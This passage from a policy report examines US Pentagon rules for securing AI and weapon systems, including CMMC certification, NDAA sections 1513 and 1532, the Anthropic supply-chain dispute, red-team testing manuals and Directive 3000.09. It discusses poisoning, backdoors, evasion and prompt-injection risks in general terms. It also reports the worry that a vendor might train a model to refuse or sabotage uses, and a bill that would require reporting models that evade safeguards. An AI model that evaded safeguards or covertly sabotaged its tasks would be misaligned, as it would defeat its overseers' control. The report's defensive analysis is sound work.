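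In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) looked at five weapon programmes and found that the contracts for three of them contained no cybersecurity requirements when awarded. Some contracts also did not state how the government would check the work or on what grounds it could reject it. Only the Air Force had service-wide guidance on putting such requirements into contracts, so GAO recommended that the Army, Navy and Marine Corps write their own. The Pentagon agreed, except that it wanted the Navy's guidance to cover the Marines too.

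The finding is old and covers only five programmes. Buyers of AI also have more guidance, since the Tailoring Guide lists controls they could copy into a contract, but someone still has to include them. A contractor that meets every written requirement can expect payment, even if the contract doesn't require the model to withstand attempts to deceive it.

### What the contract rules protect

The main security rules in Pentagon contracts protect information on the contractor's computers but set no standard for the product. They cover two categories of unclassified information, while classified information has separate rules. Federal contract information is non-public material that the government supplies, or that a company produces for it, under a contract. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is more sensitive, and a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies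 to restrict its handling.

Companies that hold federal contract information must meet 15 basic security requirements. For controlled unclassified information (CUI), clause 252.204-7012 of the Pentagon's acquisition regulation requires contractors to provide "adequate security". This generally means meeting the 110 requirements in NIST's Special Publication 800-171, which cover areas such as staff training, two-step login and monitoring. Contractors must also report cyber incidents within 72 hours, preserve copies of the affected systems and give the Pentagon access to them. They must pass the same duties on to certain subcontractors.

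These rules cover some models better than others. Aerial photographs the Army gave the drone's contractor would probably count as CUI, and weights the contractor trained on them for the Army might too. A general-purpose model that a company developed for all its customers probably would not, because the definition of CUI excludes information that a company holds on its own systems if it neither came from the government nor was created for the government. A brigade's staff could therefore rely daily on a language model whose weights this clause does not protect.

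The 110 requirements are also meant mainly to keep information confidential. Restricting who can open the folder of photographs makes both theft and poisoning harder. But a contractor could meet every requirement and still train on photographs that an outside labelling firm had mislabelled, because NIST did not write the requirements to test whether data is correct.

### Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification

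For years the Pentagon largely took contractors' word that they met the requirements. Its inspector general reported in 2019 that contractors met them inconsistently. A 2022 review of ten research contractors found all ten in violation, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*. Ten companies are too few to represent 200,000, but the result casts doubt on relying on contractors' word.

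The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) mostly checks whether companies meet existing requirements and adds few of its own. The Pentagon simplified the first version, from 2020, after complaints that it was too complex and expensive. The final rule for the CMMC programme came out in October 2024, and the contract rule took effect on 10 November 2025. The staff of each defence programme choose the certification level according to how sensitive the information is, and bidders must have reached that level by the time of the award.

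| Level | Information handled | Requirements | Assessor under the original plan | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | The company itself, every year | No change |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | The company itself or, for defence-related CUI, an accredited outside firm, every three years | The company itself, with selected government checks |
| 3 | CUI that needs more protection | 110, plus 24 against highly capable attackers | The Pentagon's own assessment centre, every three years | On hold |

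An outside assessor reads a company's policies and technical records, interviews its employees and tests some of its safeguards. At the drone contractor, the assessor might try to log in to the photograph server without the second authentication step. Assessments are done by private firms, which a private accreditation body, The Cyber AB, authorises after the Pentagon's assessment centre has checked the firms' own systems. By December 2025 the United States had 92 authorised firms and 633 certified assessors.

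### The suspension of July 2026

The Pentagon planned to introduce CMMC in phases. Phase 1 relied mainly on self-assessment, and Phase 2, due on 10 November 2026, would have made outside assessments a common condition for contracts that involve CUI. On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended Phase 2 and every later milestone. The Pentagon also told contracting officers to remove the Phase 2 and 3 requirements from contracts that already contained them, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements and Launches Review of Cybersecurity Certification* (2026).

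The suspension did not change the duty to protect information. Contractors must still meet the 110 requirements, post their scores in a government database and affirm each year that they still comply. According to the Department of War's page on the programme, a Level 2 company can pass with some gaps if it closes them within 180 days. Because of the suspension, someone who works for the drone's contractor now decides whether it has closed its gaps.

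Contractors that make false statements about their security face a legal risk. *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (Ramish and Prince, 2026) discusses the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes false claims for payment. The threat of a lawsuit probably makes some executives read their self-assessments more carefully. But a lawsuit comes after the fact, and the money would not recover stolen model weights.

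#### Cost, assessors and what a certificate proves

The Pentagon's main reason was the burden on small companies. In Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, Chief Information Officer Kirsten Davies cites Small Business Administration reports and refers to "prohibitive compliance costs". In her memorandum, she called the programme "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the defence industry quickly. The Pentagon also cited a severe shortage of assessors.

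The Pentagon estimates that a small company's first outside assessment at Level 2 would cost about $102,000, with about $31,000 going to the assessors and the rest to preparation, paperwork and staff time. The Small Business Administration puts total costs at up to about $594,000. CSIS points out that much of the expense comes from installing safeguards that contractors should have had since 2017, and that the suspension doesn't remove that duty. A company that saves the full $594,000 because of the suspension has therefore probably stopped protecting the information.

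Even so, the assessment alone is a serious obstacle for a new drone company, which may have to pay for it before winning any defence work, while an established rival already has a compliant network. The Pentagon declined to promise reimbursement. Large contractors have also demanded Level 2 from small subcontractors that handle no CUI, in case they need to share some later. CSIS suggests offering loans or grants, narrowing the definitions of CUI, and discouraging large contractors from making such demands. These remedies would address the cost while keeping the outside assessment.

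The shortage of assessors was foreseeable. In March 2026 GAO reported that the Pentagon had not documented how it would cope if private firms could not meet demand, and warned that frequent waivers could undermine the programme. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to plan for such problems. Four months later it cited the shortage as a reason to suspend the phase that needed the assessors, a pause that is unlikely to encourage people to train for the job.

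Davies has a better argument about what certification measures. She says in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) that "compliance doesn't equal security", because an assessment describes one moment while attacks change constantly. She adds that CMMC concentrated on data and neglected production-line machinery, which an enemy could also sabotage. Both criticisms are fair. An assessment from two years ago is little help in finding out who logged in to the drone contractor's photograph server last week. But a Level 2 self-assessment also takes place only every three years, so the interim arrangement has the same weakness and no longer includes an independent assessor.

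Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, writes in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026) that this is not the moment to loosen the standard. The Cyber AB, whose role depends on outside assessments, told the Pentagon that it supports cutting duplicate documentation and inconsistent interpretations, but it defends the use of private assessors as the opposite of bureaucracy.

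#### The reform so far

A task force had 60 days to review the whole programme. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026) reports that it included purchasing, intelligence and security officials, as well as the Small Business Administration and the White House, and that Davies promised to publish its report. She said in September that the Pentagon had received more than 1,100 responses from industry, over half of which supported the pause and some reform. Companies complained in particular that the Pentagon marks CUI inconsistently, so they cannot tell what they have to protect.

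Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported on 27 October that the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps. *CMMC Pause*, a summary by the security company Hive Systems, says these included clearer guidance for assessors, better marking, credit for work done under other security frameworks and possibly a narrower restart of Phase 2. The Pentagon had approved none of them. Hive Systems also describes internal Pentagon summaries of 997 responses, in which companies often attributed their costs to software licences, specialised systems and documentation. Some also complained about assessors' fees, but the range of costs cited supports CSIS's view that the assessment was only part of the burden.

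DiMolfetta, Wilkers and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber auditor sues Pentagon over pause on CMMC audit requirements*, report that a Florida assessment firm sued over the suspension in December, alleging that the Pentagon bypassed public rulemaking. The firm has a commercial interest in outside assessments, but its legal argument may still be right.

### Section 1513 of the 2026 NDAA

US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Pentagon to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it acquires, based partly on CMMC. The Pentagon must then write contract rules that make suppliers apply the framework.

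The definition covers an AI system that the Pentagon acquires and every component involved in developing and deploying it. It lists source code, weights, methods and algorithms, the data used in development, and the software used to evaluate whether the system is trustworthy. This closes much of the gap left by the rules on CUI, because the definition covers weights whether or not anyone has marked them as sensitive. Including the evaluation software is also sensible, because an intruder who altered the drone contractor's test program could make a poisoned model appear to pass.

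Section 1513 defines a "covered entity" as one that has a contract or other agreement with the Pentagon to develop, deploy, store or host such AI. The drone's contractor qualifies. The firm it hired to label photographs may not, since that firm's contract is with the contractor. An unrelated developer who published the general image model the contractor started from does not qualify. The Pentagon could make contractors pass the duties down to subcontractors, as it already does with clause 7012, but section 1513 does not say so explicitly.

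The framework must address insider threats, training, counterfeit parts, data poisoning, tampering, theft and accidental exposure. It must also include continuous monitoring, procedures for reporting incidents and an evaluation of commercial monitoring products. Unlike section 1512, the text mentions data poisoning by name. It does not mention evasion attacks, but the duty to cover "all relevant aspects" of security could include them.

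The framework must require protection proportional to the harm that theft or tampering could do to national security or foreign policy. It must give priority to the most capable systems, which are likely to attract the most skilled attackers. Congress did not set the number of tiers, but it required the strictest one to offer protection similar to that of national security systems, a legal category that includes intelligence systems, military command systems and equipment integral to weapons.

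Matching the protection of a national security system could be a large change for a leading AI company. It might need to isolate the computers holding its model weights, vet more of its staff and restrict who can enter the building. It would probably have to take these steps for a commercial model that millions of civilians also use. Congress asked the Pentagon to design the extra requirements to cover software in general where feasible, with some components specific to highly capable AI.

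The Pentagon has to tailor the requirements narrowly to each kind of technology and task, so a company that only stores a model should not face the rules for one that trains it. It must also weigh the benefits of security against how much the requirements would slow the development and deployment of AI. This is reasonable, because a rule that drove away the best supplier could leave troops with a worse and perhaps less secure model. But the benefits are harder to measure than the delays. Managers can count the weeks that a security review adds to a project, but a successful theft of weights may leave no trace and nobody can count the thefts that a rule prevented, so even an honest comparison could favour speed.

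**When it takes effect.** The framework must include an implementation plan with timelines, resources and measures of progress, and the Pentagon must seek to work with industry and universities on it. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that Congress set no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. Congress required only a status update to the defence committees within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. The Pentagon had no duty to publish that update, and whether it sent one is unconfirmed. No framework has been published, and section 1513 places no obligations on suppliers until one exists and the Pentagon has written it into contracts. CMMC took almost six years to go from the law that ordered it to the first contracts.

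#### Building on a partly suspended scheme

Section 1513 requires the Pentagon, as far as feasible, to implement the framework as an extension of existing ones, including CMMC. Seven months after the law took effect, the Pentagon suspended most of the checks CMMC was supposed to provide.

The Pentagon could still use the scheme's 110 existing requirements, add others on the provenance of training data and the storage of weights, and put them all in a contract clause. Verifying compliance is harder. The natural starting point for the most capable models would be Level 3, which has government assessors and extra requirements against highly capable attackers, but it is on hold. Without it, a developer could end up certifying for itself that it protects its weights about as well as the Pentagon protects a command system.

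The words "to the maximum extent feasible" would let the Pentagon send government assessors to the few companies that build the most capable models while leaving the wider scheme suspended. The argument about small businesses hardly applies to these companies. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with four leading AI developers were worth up to $200 million each, and the highest assessment cost in its published CMMC estimates, about $118,000, is less than 0.1 per cent of that. Matching the protection of a national security system would cost them far more than an assessment, but they also have more to lose.

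Small suppliers pose the harder problem. The drone's contractor may have only thirty employees, but its model could still send artillery onto the wrong target. CMMC assessors are trained to check logins and encryption, and would need new skills to judge whether someone had poisoned a set of training photographs. The continuous checks Davies wants from the reform may suit a model that changes every month better than a visit every three years would. But the Pentagon would be adding AI requirements to a scheme whose final form is still unknown.

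### The ban on AI from certain countries

Section 1532 of the 2026 NDAA requires the Pentagon to keep AI from certain suppliers off its systems and devices, and bars contractors from using it to perform Pentagon contracts. The ban covers AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and High Flyer, the investment firm behind it, as well as from other companies with ties to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The law allows exceptions for purposes such as research and testing, so specialists can still study how a Chinese model behaves.

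Banning models by country of origin is crude but has a technical justification. Inspectors cannot reliably find a well-made backdoor in a model's weights, so they have to rely partly on who trained the model and whether that developer had a reason to plant one. Developers have such a reason if their government can compel them to cooperate.

The ban is hard to apply because a developer can download an open Chinese model, train it further and publish it under a new name. The drone's contractor might pick it up from a public repository without knowing where it came from. Enforcement therefore depends on provenance records, which the Tailoring Guide recommends but contractors do not always keep. A model from an acceptable country can also be unsafe. An American developer, for example, may have trained its model on poisoned photographs or had its weights stolen by a spy.

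### Anthropic and the vendor as a security risk

In early 2026 the Pentagon also designated an American company, Anthropic, a supply-chain risk, which allows it to exclude the company from contracts for sensitive systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had sought assurances that the military would not use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government had refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon left Anthropic out of its agreements in May.

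The government argues that Anthropic's ability to influence its models is a security risk. A company that objects to some military uses could train a model to refuse them or to perform them badly. It could also change the model in an update or withdraw it, perhaps during a war. The buyer might not notice such a change in time, since it can be as hard to find as a backdoor. Commanders have good reason to worry about a tool that might stop working when they need it.

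Anthropic replied in court filings that it could not switch off or alter a model already running on the military's own networks, and that any update would need the government's approval. It also argued that the designation punished it for its public position on how the military should use AI. On this view, the Pentagon could buy from another supplier but could not label a company a security threat because the two had failed to agree on terms.

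Federal courts have reached opposite results under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, with the majority accepting the government's argument about influence over the models. The laws' wording may help explain the split. The law in the California case defines supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, while the law in the appeals case refers to "any person", which more easily includes a domestic supplier.

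The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reported that Anthropic made the request on 13 October. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reported that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. The designation it upheld therefore remains in force despite the company's victory in California.

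The government's security argument is too broad, because every company that trains a model influences it, including the eight that signed agreements in May. Anthropic differs from them in having announced its objections. This may show that it is more likely to interfere, but a supplier planning secret sabotage would be unlikely to advertise its motive. Anthropic's reply is also incomplete. Keeping a fixed copy of the model on an isolated network stops the supplier from changing it later, but does not remove behaviour that the supplier trained into it before delivery.

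The Pentagon could reduce both problems by applying the same conditions to all its suppliers. It could keep its own copy of each model, check the file's hash before use, test every update before accepting it, and have a second supplier ready. These precautions would also help against an intruder or a dishonest employee at a company that has no dispute with the Pentagon.

### The October 2026 Senate bill

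Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, have proposed reporting requirements for all large AI suppliers. Their Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act was made public in October 2026. Vincent describes it as an attempt to use the Pentagon's buying power before Congress passes wider rules for the industry. Banks stresses foreign theft and insider threats, while Gillibrand says the Pentagon is deploying powerful AI without "commonsense guardrails".

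The Pentagon would have 180 days to issue regulations for companies whose AI agreements with it are worth $100 million or more, subject to some further conditions. These companies would have to disclose:

- their security practices and who has access to the weights and training
- suspected incidents, including unauthorised access, theft and sabotage
- cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without a prompt

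They would have to report a national security incident, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours of discovering it. They would have to report a serious vulnerability or worrying model behaviour within seven days of discovering that the problem was material. At least every 90 days, they would also certify that their information was still accurate and complete.

The quarterly certification suits models better than a three-year assessment because a company may release several versions in a year. The threshold is less convincing because contract value, though easy to check, is only a rough guide to the harm a compromised model could do. The bill would probably cover the developers with $200 million contracts, but the small company behind the drone would report nothing under it, even if its model helped to choose many targets.

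The bill also makes reporting compulsory but security guidance voluntary. A company could comply by accurately reporting to the Pentagon every 90 days that too many of its employees could copy the weights, without fixing the problem. To make the company fix it, officials would need a contract clause of the kind section 1513 orders, which the Pentagon has not yet published.

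## Security testing before a weapon is fielded

A contractor can protect its own computers well and still deliver a drone that an enemy can hijack or fool, so the Pentagon has testers attack the drone itself before soldiers depend on it. Developmental tests take place while engineers can still change the design, mainly to find and fix faults. Operational tests come later, when an agency outside the programme office watches ordinary soldiers use the finished system under simulated enemy action.

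### From a diagram to a live attack

The newest rules for the developmental stage are in the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a manual that took effect on 25 February. It covers all Pentagon systems, including laboratory prototypes and older weapons that have changed since they entered service.

First, a group of engineers, testers and other specialists maps the attack surface in a diagram, showing every route by which someone could reach or influence the system. For the reconnaissance drone, the diagram would show the firm that labelled the photographs, the public repository, the radio link, the laptop's ports and the operator. Under AI, the manual's list of things to examine includes poisoning, model extraction, and "altered analytics and other attacks". Evasion isn't listed by name, so the diagram will include a tank painted to fool the model only if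 someone in the group thinks of it.

The group then holds a kind of war game, which the Pentagon calls a mission-based cyber risk assessment. People playing attackers and defenders work out with operators and design engineers how each attack would affect a particular mission. They write up attack scenarios, rank the suspected weaknesses and recommend what to test. The ranking matters because skilled testers are scarce. For example, a crashed ground station might rank below a forged sighting because the operator would notice the crash.

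The next step is a cooperative search for vulnerabilities, in which the system's makers and administrators help the testers. The testers start with documents and accounts that a real attacker would have to steal. They scan the software, try to break in and check that earlier repairs hold. Several rounds of testing and fixing take place during development, some at the contractor's site with government observers and some in government facilities. Operational testers later make a cooperative assessment of the finished system. These tests produce a list of demonstrated weaknesses, with the severity of each and evidence about which fixes worked.

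The 2026 manual bars testers from leaving out a component or changing a test plan on the grounds that they know the component will fail. Without that rule, a manager who knew a drone's radio link was weak could keep the link out of the test and therefore out of the report.

The last step is the adversarial assessment. A red team attacks the system using the methods of a likely enemy, while a military unit tries to carry out a realistic mission with it and the usual network defenders do their jobs. By this point the testers know that weaknesses exist, so they measure how much the attack harms the mission and how well the unit detects it and recovers. If the red team forges a sighting of tanks, for example, they check whether the brigade's staff orders a strike, how long it takes anyone to notice the forgery, and how soon the staff can trust the reports again.

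Programmes can also run "purple team" tests, which mix adversarial and cooperative methods. Defenders probably learn more per hour this way because the attackers can explain what they did, but the test is less like a surprise attack.

Red teams normally need official certification. The 2026 manual drops that requirement for tests on closed ranges, where the system also needs no authorisation to operate. This makes early testing much easier for a small drone company. But a closed range removes the connections that many real attackers would use, so a good result there is weak evidence that the system will be secure once connected.

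### Who can stop a weapon

When the government is about to accept a product, the test team can only recommend taking it or sending it back, and the programme manager decides. The authorising official can refuse an authorisation to operate. The 2026 manual strengthens that official's position by requiring cyber developmental testing before every authorisation decision and requiring programme managers to hand over all current results. This narrows the gap that Courtney described between security approval and testing, but only for the attacks that the testers chose to try.

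The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can insist on a proper test and report a bad result to people who control the money, but cannot veto the purchase. By law, operational testing of a major weapon programme cannot start until the director approves the test plan, and the programme cannot go beyond low-rate production until the director has reported the results to the Secretary and to Congress. The report does not have to be favourable, so the official in charge of the purchase can read that a red team took control of the weapon and still buy it.

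Small programmes are usually not on the director's oversight list, and the service that wants the weapon also approves its test plan. A cheap drone would probably be in this group.

### What testers found in 2018 and afterwards

The best-known evidence on how weapons fare in these tests is GAO's *DOD Just Beginning to Grapple with Scale of Vulnerabilities* (2018). GAO reviewed the Pentagon's reports on cyber tests of selected weapon systems between 2012 and 2017 and interviewed officials, but did not test the weapons itself. Testers had routinely found vulnerabilities that could affect missions in nearly all the systems under development.

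In one test, a two-person team took an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to gain full control of it. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. One red team made a message appear on users' screens telling them to insert coins to continue. In another test, the team repeatedly crashed a system, but the operators suspected nothing because it often crashed on its own. Many of the testers used simple tools. Programme officials dismissed some of the results as unrealistic.

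Programmes did not always fix the flaws that testers found. In one programme, a later test showed that engineers had corrected only one of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment. Officials said they had identified a solution but that a contractor error had kept it from being put in place.

These cases come from selected reports, so they do not show what share of all American weapons two testers could take over in a day. They are also old, and GAO did not study machine-learned models separately. The review is still a useful warning about behaviour, because default passwords and forgotten repairs have little to do with technology, and a weapon with an added model can still fail in all the ordinary ways.

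GAO's 2021 follow-up criticised the missing requirements in contracts but also reported progress, including more cyber testing and better access to experts. The fiscal year 2024 report from DOT&E, the operational test office, identified testing in commercial clouds as a newer problem. An intruder who gets into the cloud that hosts a command system may not need to attack the system itself, but a provider that rents the same computers to other customers has good reason to limit what a military red team may do to those computers. The 2026 manual instructs testers to work out who is responsible for each part of a cloud service and check what the contract allows. If the contract gives testers no right to attack the provider's layer, they may have to rely on the provider's own tests.

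### Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

Ordinary cyber tests apply to any military system, but weapons that select or track targets by themselves also come under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). President Trump ordered a revision in June 2026, but it is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon has issued one.

The 2023 text is best known for requiring that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it also sets security requirements. Designers must include cybersecurity features and anti-tamper mechanisms, which make a captured weapon harder to open, copy or alter. The strength of these protections should match the harm that could result if the weapon attacked the wrong target or an outsider interfered with it. If a weapon contains AI, the service that owns it must design it to withstand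 adversarial attacks and spoofing (false signals that imitate real ones).

Directive 3000.09 defines failure unusually broadly, to include enemy cyberattacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, decoys and software errors. Under the Tailoring Guide, a tank painted to deceive a weapon is hard to classify as either a security or a performance problem. The directive avoids this difficulty because a deceived weapon counts as having failed, regardless of which office should have looked for the weakness. It requires failure to be minimised, which means reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but sets no number for what is acceptable.

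Testers must repeatedly check hardware and software for resistance to cyberattack, and test the whole weapon against an enemy who adapts. These duties apply whichever purchasing route the programme takes and whether or not the operational test office oversees it, so they would also apply to an armed version of a cheap drone. Every change made after the first operational test must go through appropriate testing to show that safety features still work. If a change affects how the weapon moves between operating states, such as from searching to attacking, the test director may require a new test of the entire system.

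Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon's autonomy with new data, so they can respond if an enemy finds a pattern that fools the model. But a quick way to send a new model to hundreds of drones would be an attractive target for intruders, so testers should check who else could use it.

In his annotated copy of the directive, Scharre (2023) points out that it added a requirement that year for relevant staff to be able to understand, audit and explain the weapon's technology and data sources. He connects this to deep learning, whose models are often hard to interpret. Programmes will probably have to satisfy the rule mostly with records of training data, model versions and decisions, which an investigator would also want after a suspected poisoning.

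#### Which weapons need senior review

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before formal development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding.

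At the first review, reviewers check that the design includes cybersecurity and anti-tamper features and that there are plans for testing under realistic enemy action. By the second review, the features must exist and the tests must have taken place. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, input data or use that could make it fail.

The need for review depends mainly on who selects the target. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The table applies the rules to imaginary armed versions of the drone.

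| How the armed drone works | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| An operator picks one tank, and the model guides the missile to it | Semi-autonomous | No |
| An operator picks a particular column of tanks, and the drone attacks vehicles in it | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The drone searches an area and attacks anything its model recognises as a tank | Autonomous | Yes |
| The drone does the same, but an operator watches and can call off an attack | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Yes |
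| The drone defends a staffed base by shooting down a sudden mass of incoming drones, and an operator can intervene | Autonomous, operator-supervised | No |

The last row reflects an exemption for supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against attacks too fast or numerous for people to handle one by one. A similar exemption covers weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, and a third covers non-lethal weapons, such as jammers, that act on equipment without physical force. The first two exemptions apply only to weapons that attack objects, not people.

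These categories make sense for deciding how much to trust a machine with a choice, but they are a rough guide to security. An intruder who feeds false images to the operator in the first row can get an ambulance destroyed by a weapon that no senior official has reviewed. The category may also depend on a software setting. A weapon with any intended autonomous mode counts as autonomous even if its users normally leave the mode off. Commanders need approval before they modify a weapon to work outside its exemption, but an enemy who gains control of the settings can make the same change without approval.

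The directive does not cover the unarmed reconnaissance drone or the command system that receives its reports, because neither is a weapon system. A false sighting can pass through both and lead to an artillery strike without any part of the chain coming under the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons.

#### Criticism of the review

Human Rights Watch (2023), which wants tighter limits on autonomous weapons, complained that nobody outside the Pentagon could tell whether the review was in use. It cited a 2019 congressional research report that identified no weapon as having gone through the process under the original 2012 directive. A Pentagon official, asked in January 2023 whether that was still true, declined to comment on individual systems.

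An empty record could mean that the rule deterred risky projects, that programmes designed their weapons to fit an exemption, or that few weapons had got far enough in development to need review. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, then the official responsible for the policy, said the directive does not cover the science and technology phase, including laboratory work and field experiments. It also does not ban any particular weapon. Kahn (2023) argues in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* that the update mainly clarified the policy, which was needed because some Pentagon leaders had seen the review as a barrier to development.

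The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate section on testing, so a drone that skipped the review would still need its cyber and operational tests. But because the directive is Pentagon policy and not a statute, the Barrier Removal Board might still be able to waive the testing section.

### What the 2024 manual adds for AI

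Directive 3000.09 requires tests against an adapting enemy but gives little detail on how to test a model. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) is more specific. The operational test office issued it on 9 December 2024, together with a general instruction, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024). The manual covers AI-enabled systems as well as autonomous ones, so it applies to unarmed drones, which the directive excludes.

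Its most useful rule is that testers must keep an independent set of test photographs that the developers never see, although the two groups may also share another set. A contractor that knew which photographs the Army would use could tune the model to them, perhaps unintentionally. No image in the independent set may appear in the training data. The set should represent real operations, include some conditions that are new to the model and allow for faulty inputs. A trusted agent helps to look after the data. However, a withheld set does not expose a backdoor unless it happens to contain the trigger, and it provides little evidence of how the model would handle a pattern that an enemy designed specifically for that model.

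The manual covers this through survivability testing, which examines whether a system can keep working under attack. The tests must include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction", and they follow procedures in the Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024). Because these tests are mandatory, someone has to try to fool the drone. This is an advance on the Tailoring Guide, which lets owners choose their controls.

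The manual does not specify how many attacks the testers should attempt or how much the attackers should know about the model. Its glossary also defines extraction as using AI to retrieve information or features from data, which is an ordinary step in data analysis and not the theft of a model. A test team that followed this definition literally could count extraction as tested without trying to steal the model.

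Testers should be able to examine the model's internals. The programme manager must give them access to its training data and technical specifications, and test agencies are to help write contracts that provide its architecture and weights. With the weights, a red team can try a white-box attack. Most enemies could not manage this at first, but it is a fair test of a drone that will eventually crash behind enemy lines, where its weights could be recovered. If a programme signs its contract before consulting the testers, the supplier may be able to refuse to provide the architecture and weights.

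The manual also requires testing the model inside the complete system. Engineers often compress a model to fit a small onboard computer, which can change its answers, so the weapon may carry a different version from the one that did well in the laboratory. Testers should study the operators too, including whether they notice when the AI does something unexpected. Each programme must document its datasets and models on data cards and model cards, which record where the data came from, what the model is for and where it performs badly.

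The largest gap is generative AI. The manual concentrates on models that learn from labelled examples, such as the drone's, and excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until test methods mature. The language model that summarises reports for the brigade therefore has no equivalent test procedure, even though it is the component most exposed to prompt injection. The Pentagon has already deployed generative models, although waiting for reliable test methods is defensible because a bad standard test can create false confidence. It is unconfirmed whether the test office has since updated the manual to include these models.

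The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the difficulties of testing machines that act with little or no help from operators. Programmes can use its advice during development, before operational testing begins.

### Who is left to do the testing

On 28 May 2025, less than six months after the manual came out, Defence Secretary Hegseth issued a memorandum cutting the operational test office, which had written the manual, from 94 people to 46 and ending its contractor support. The remaining staff would be 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. Hegseth said that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" and that the reorganisation would save more than $300 million a year.

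The justification has some merit. The Army, Navy and Air Force's own operational test agencies run most of the tests, and the director's office mainly approves their plans and judges their results. The red teams would remain if a layer of review were removed. Duplicate reviews can also delay a weapon without making it safer.

The services want the weapons and also run the agencies that test them. The central office is useful because it reports to Congress and has no programme to protect, but the cuts have left it with half the staff to read test plans that have become more technical. Dropping "non-statutory" work could also harm AI testing. The law requires the office to approve plans and write reports for major programmes, but no statute requires it to work out how to test a language model. If its 46 people have time only for work the law requires, the missing chapter on generative AI may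 well be delayed.

Skilled testers were already hard to get. The Department of War manual of February 2026 tells programmes to plan around "low-supply but high-demand" test teams and equipment. A rule that requires cyber tests before every authorisation decision will increase that demand.

The Pentagon office that oversees responsible AI, the department's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy, is also short-staffed. This matters for security because Directive 3000.09 relies on the Responsible AI strategy to define "robust AI", the quality that should help a weapon resist adversarial attacks. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026. That month, officials told GAO of 378 uses of AI across the Pentagon.

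The figures come from a GAO inquiry published on 14 October. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that the Chief Digital and AI Office writes the central guidance and the services and agencies carry it out, so the three people were not trying to inspect 378 systems by themselves. GAO also found that the forum where the central office and the services settle problems had no defined roles or meeting schedule. It recommended defining both and dealing with the staff shortage. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on similar AI problems.

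Testing is losing independence as well as staff. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the Chief Digital and AI Office, which had reported to the Deputy Secretary, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. That under secretary's conflicting duties already include the Barrier Removal Board and Maven's authorisation. The under secretary also approves exceptions to the new cyber testing manual for many of the largest programmes and reviews autonomous weapons before development. A tester who thinks a deadline is unsafe may therefore have to complain to the official who set it.

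#### The model assessment team in section 1533

Congress tried to add some central capacity through Section 1533 of the 2026 NDAA, which required the Pentagon to set up a cross-functional team by 1 June 2026 to assess and oversee AI models. The team, led by the Chief Digital and AI Officer, has until 1 June 2027 to produce a standard framework for assessing models across the Pentagon. It is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon set up the team on time.

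If the framework covers language models, it could fill part of the gap in the 2024 manual, since the services could share one test instead of each inventing its own. But a cross-functional team draws its members from existing offices, so it does not by itself add testers. It can make the scarce testers more productive by preventing duplicated work.

The timetable is also slow compared with the one for deployment. The House Armed Services Committee's subcommittee draft for 2027 would set a goal of putting new AI systems on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. Security review and adversarial testing would have to fit into that month. Testers could do this if they had automated tests ready and could focus on what had changed from the previous model. Without an agreed framework, they would spend much of the month deciding what to test.

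### Rewriting the autonomous weapons policy

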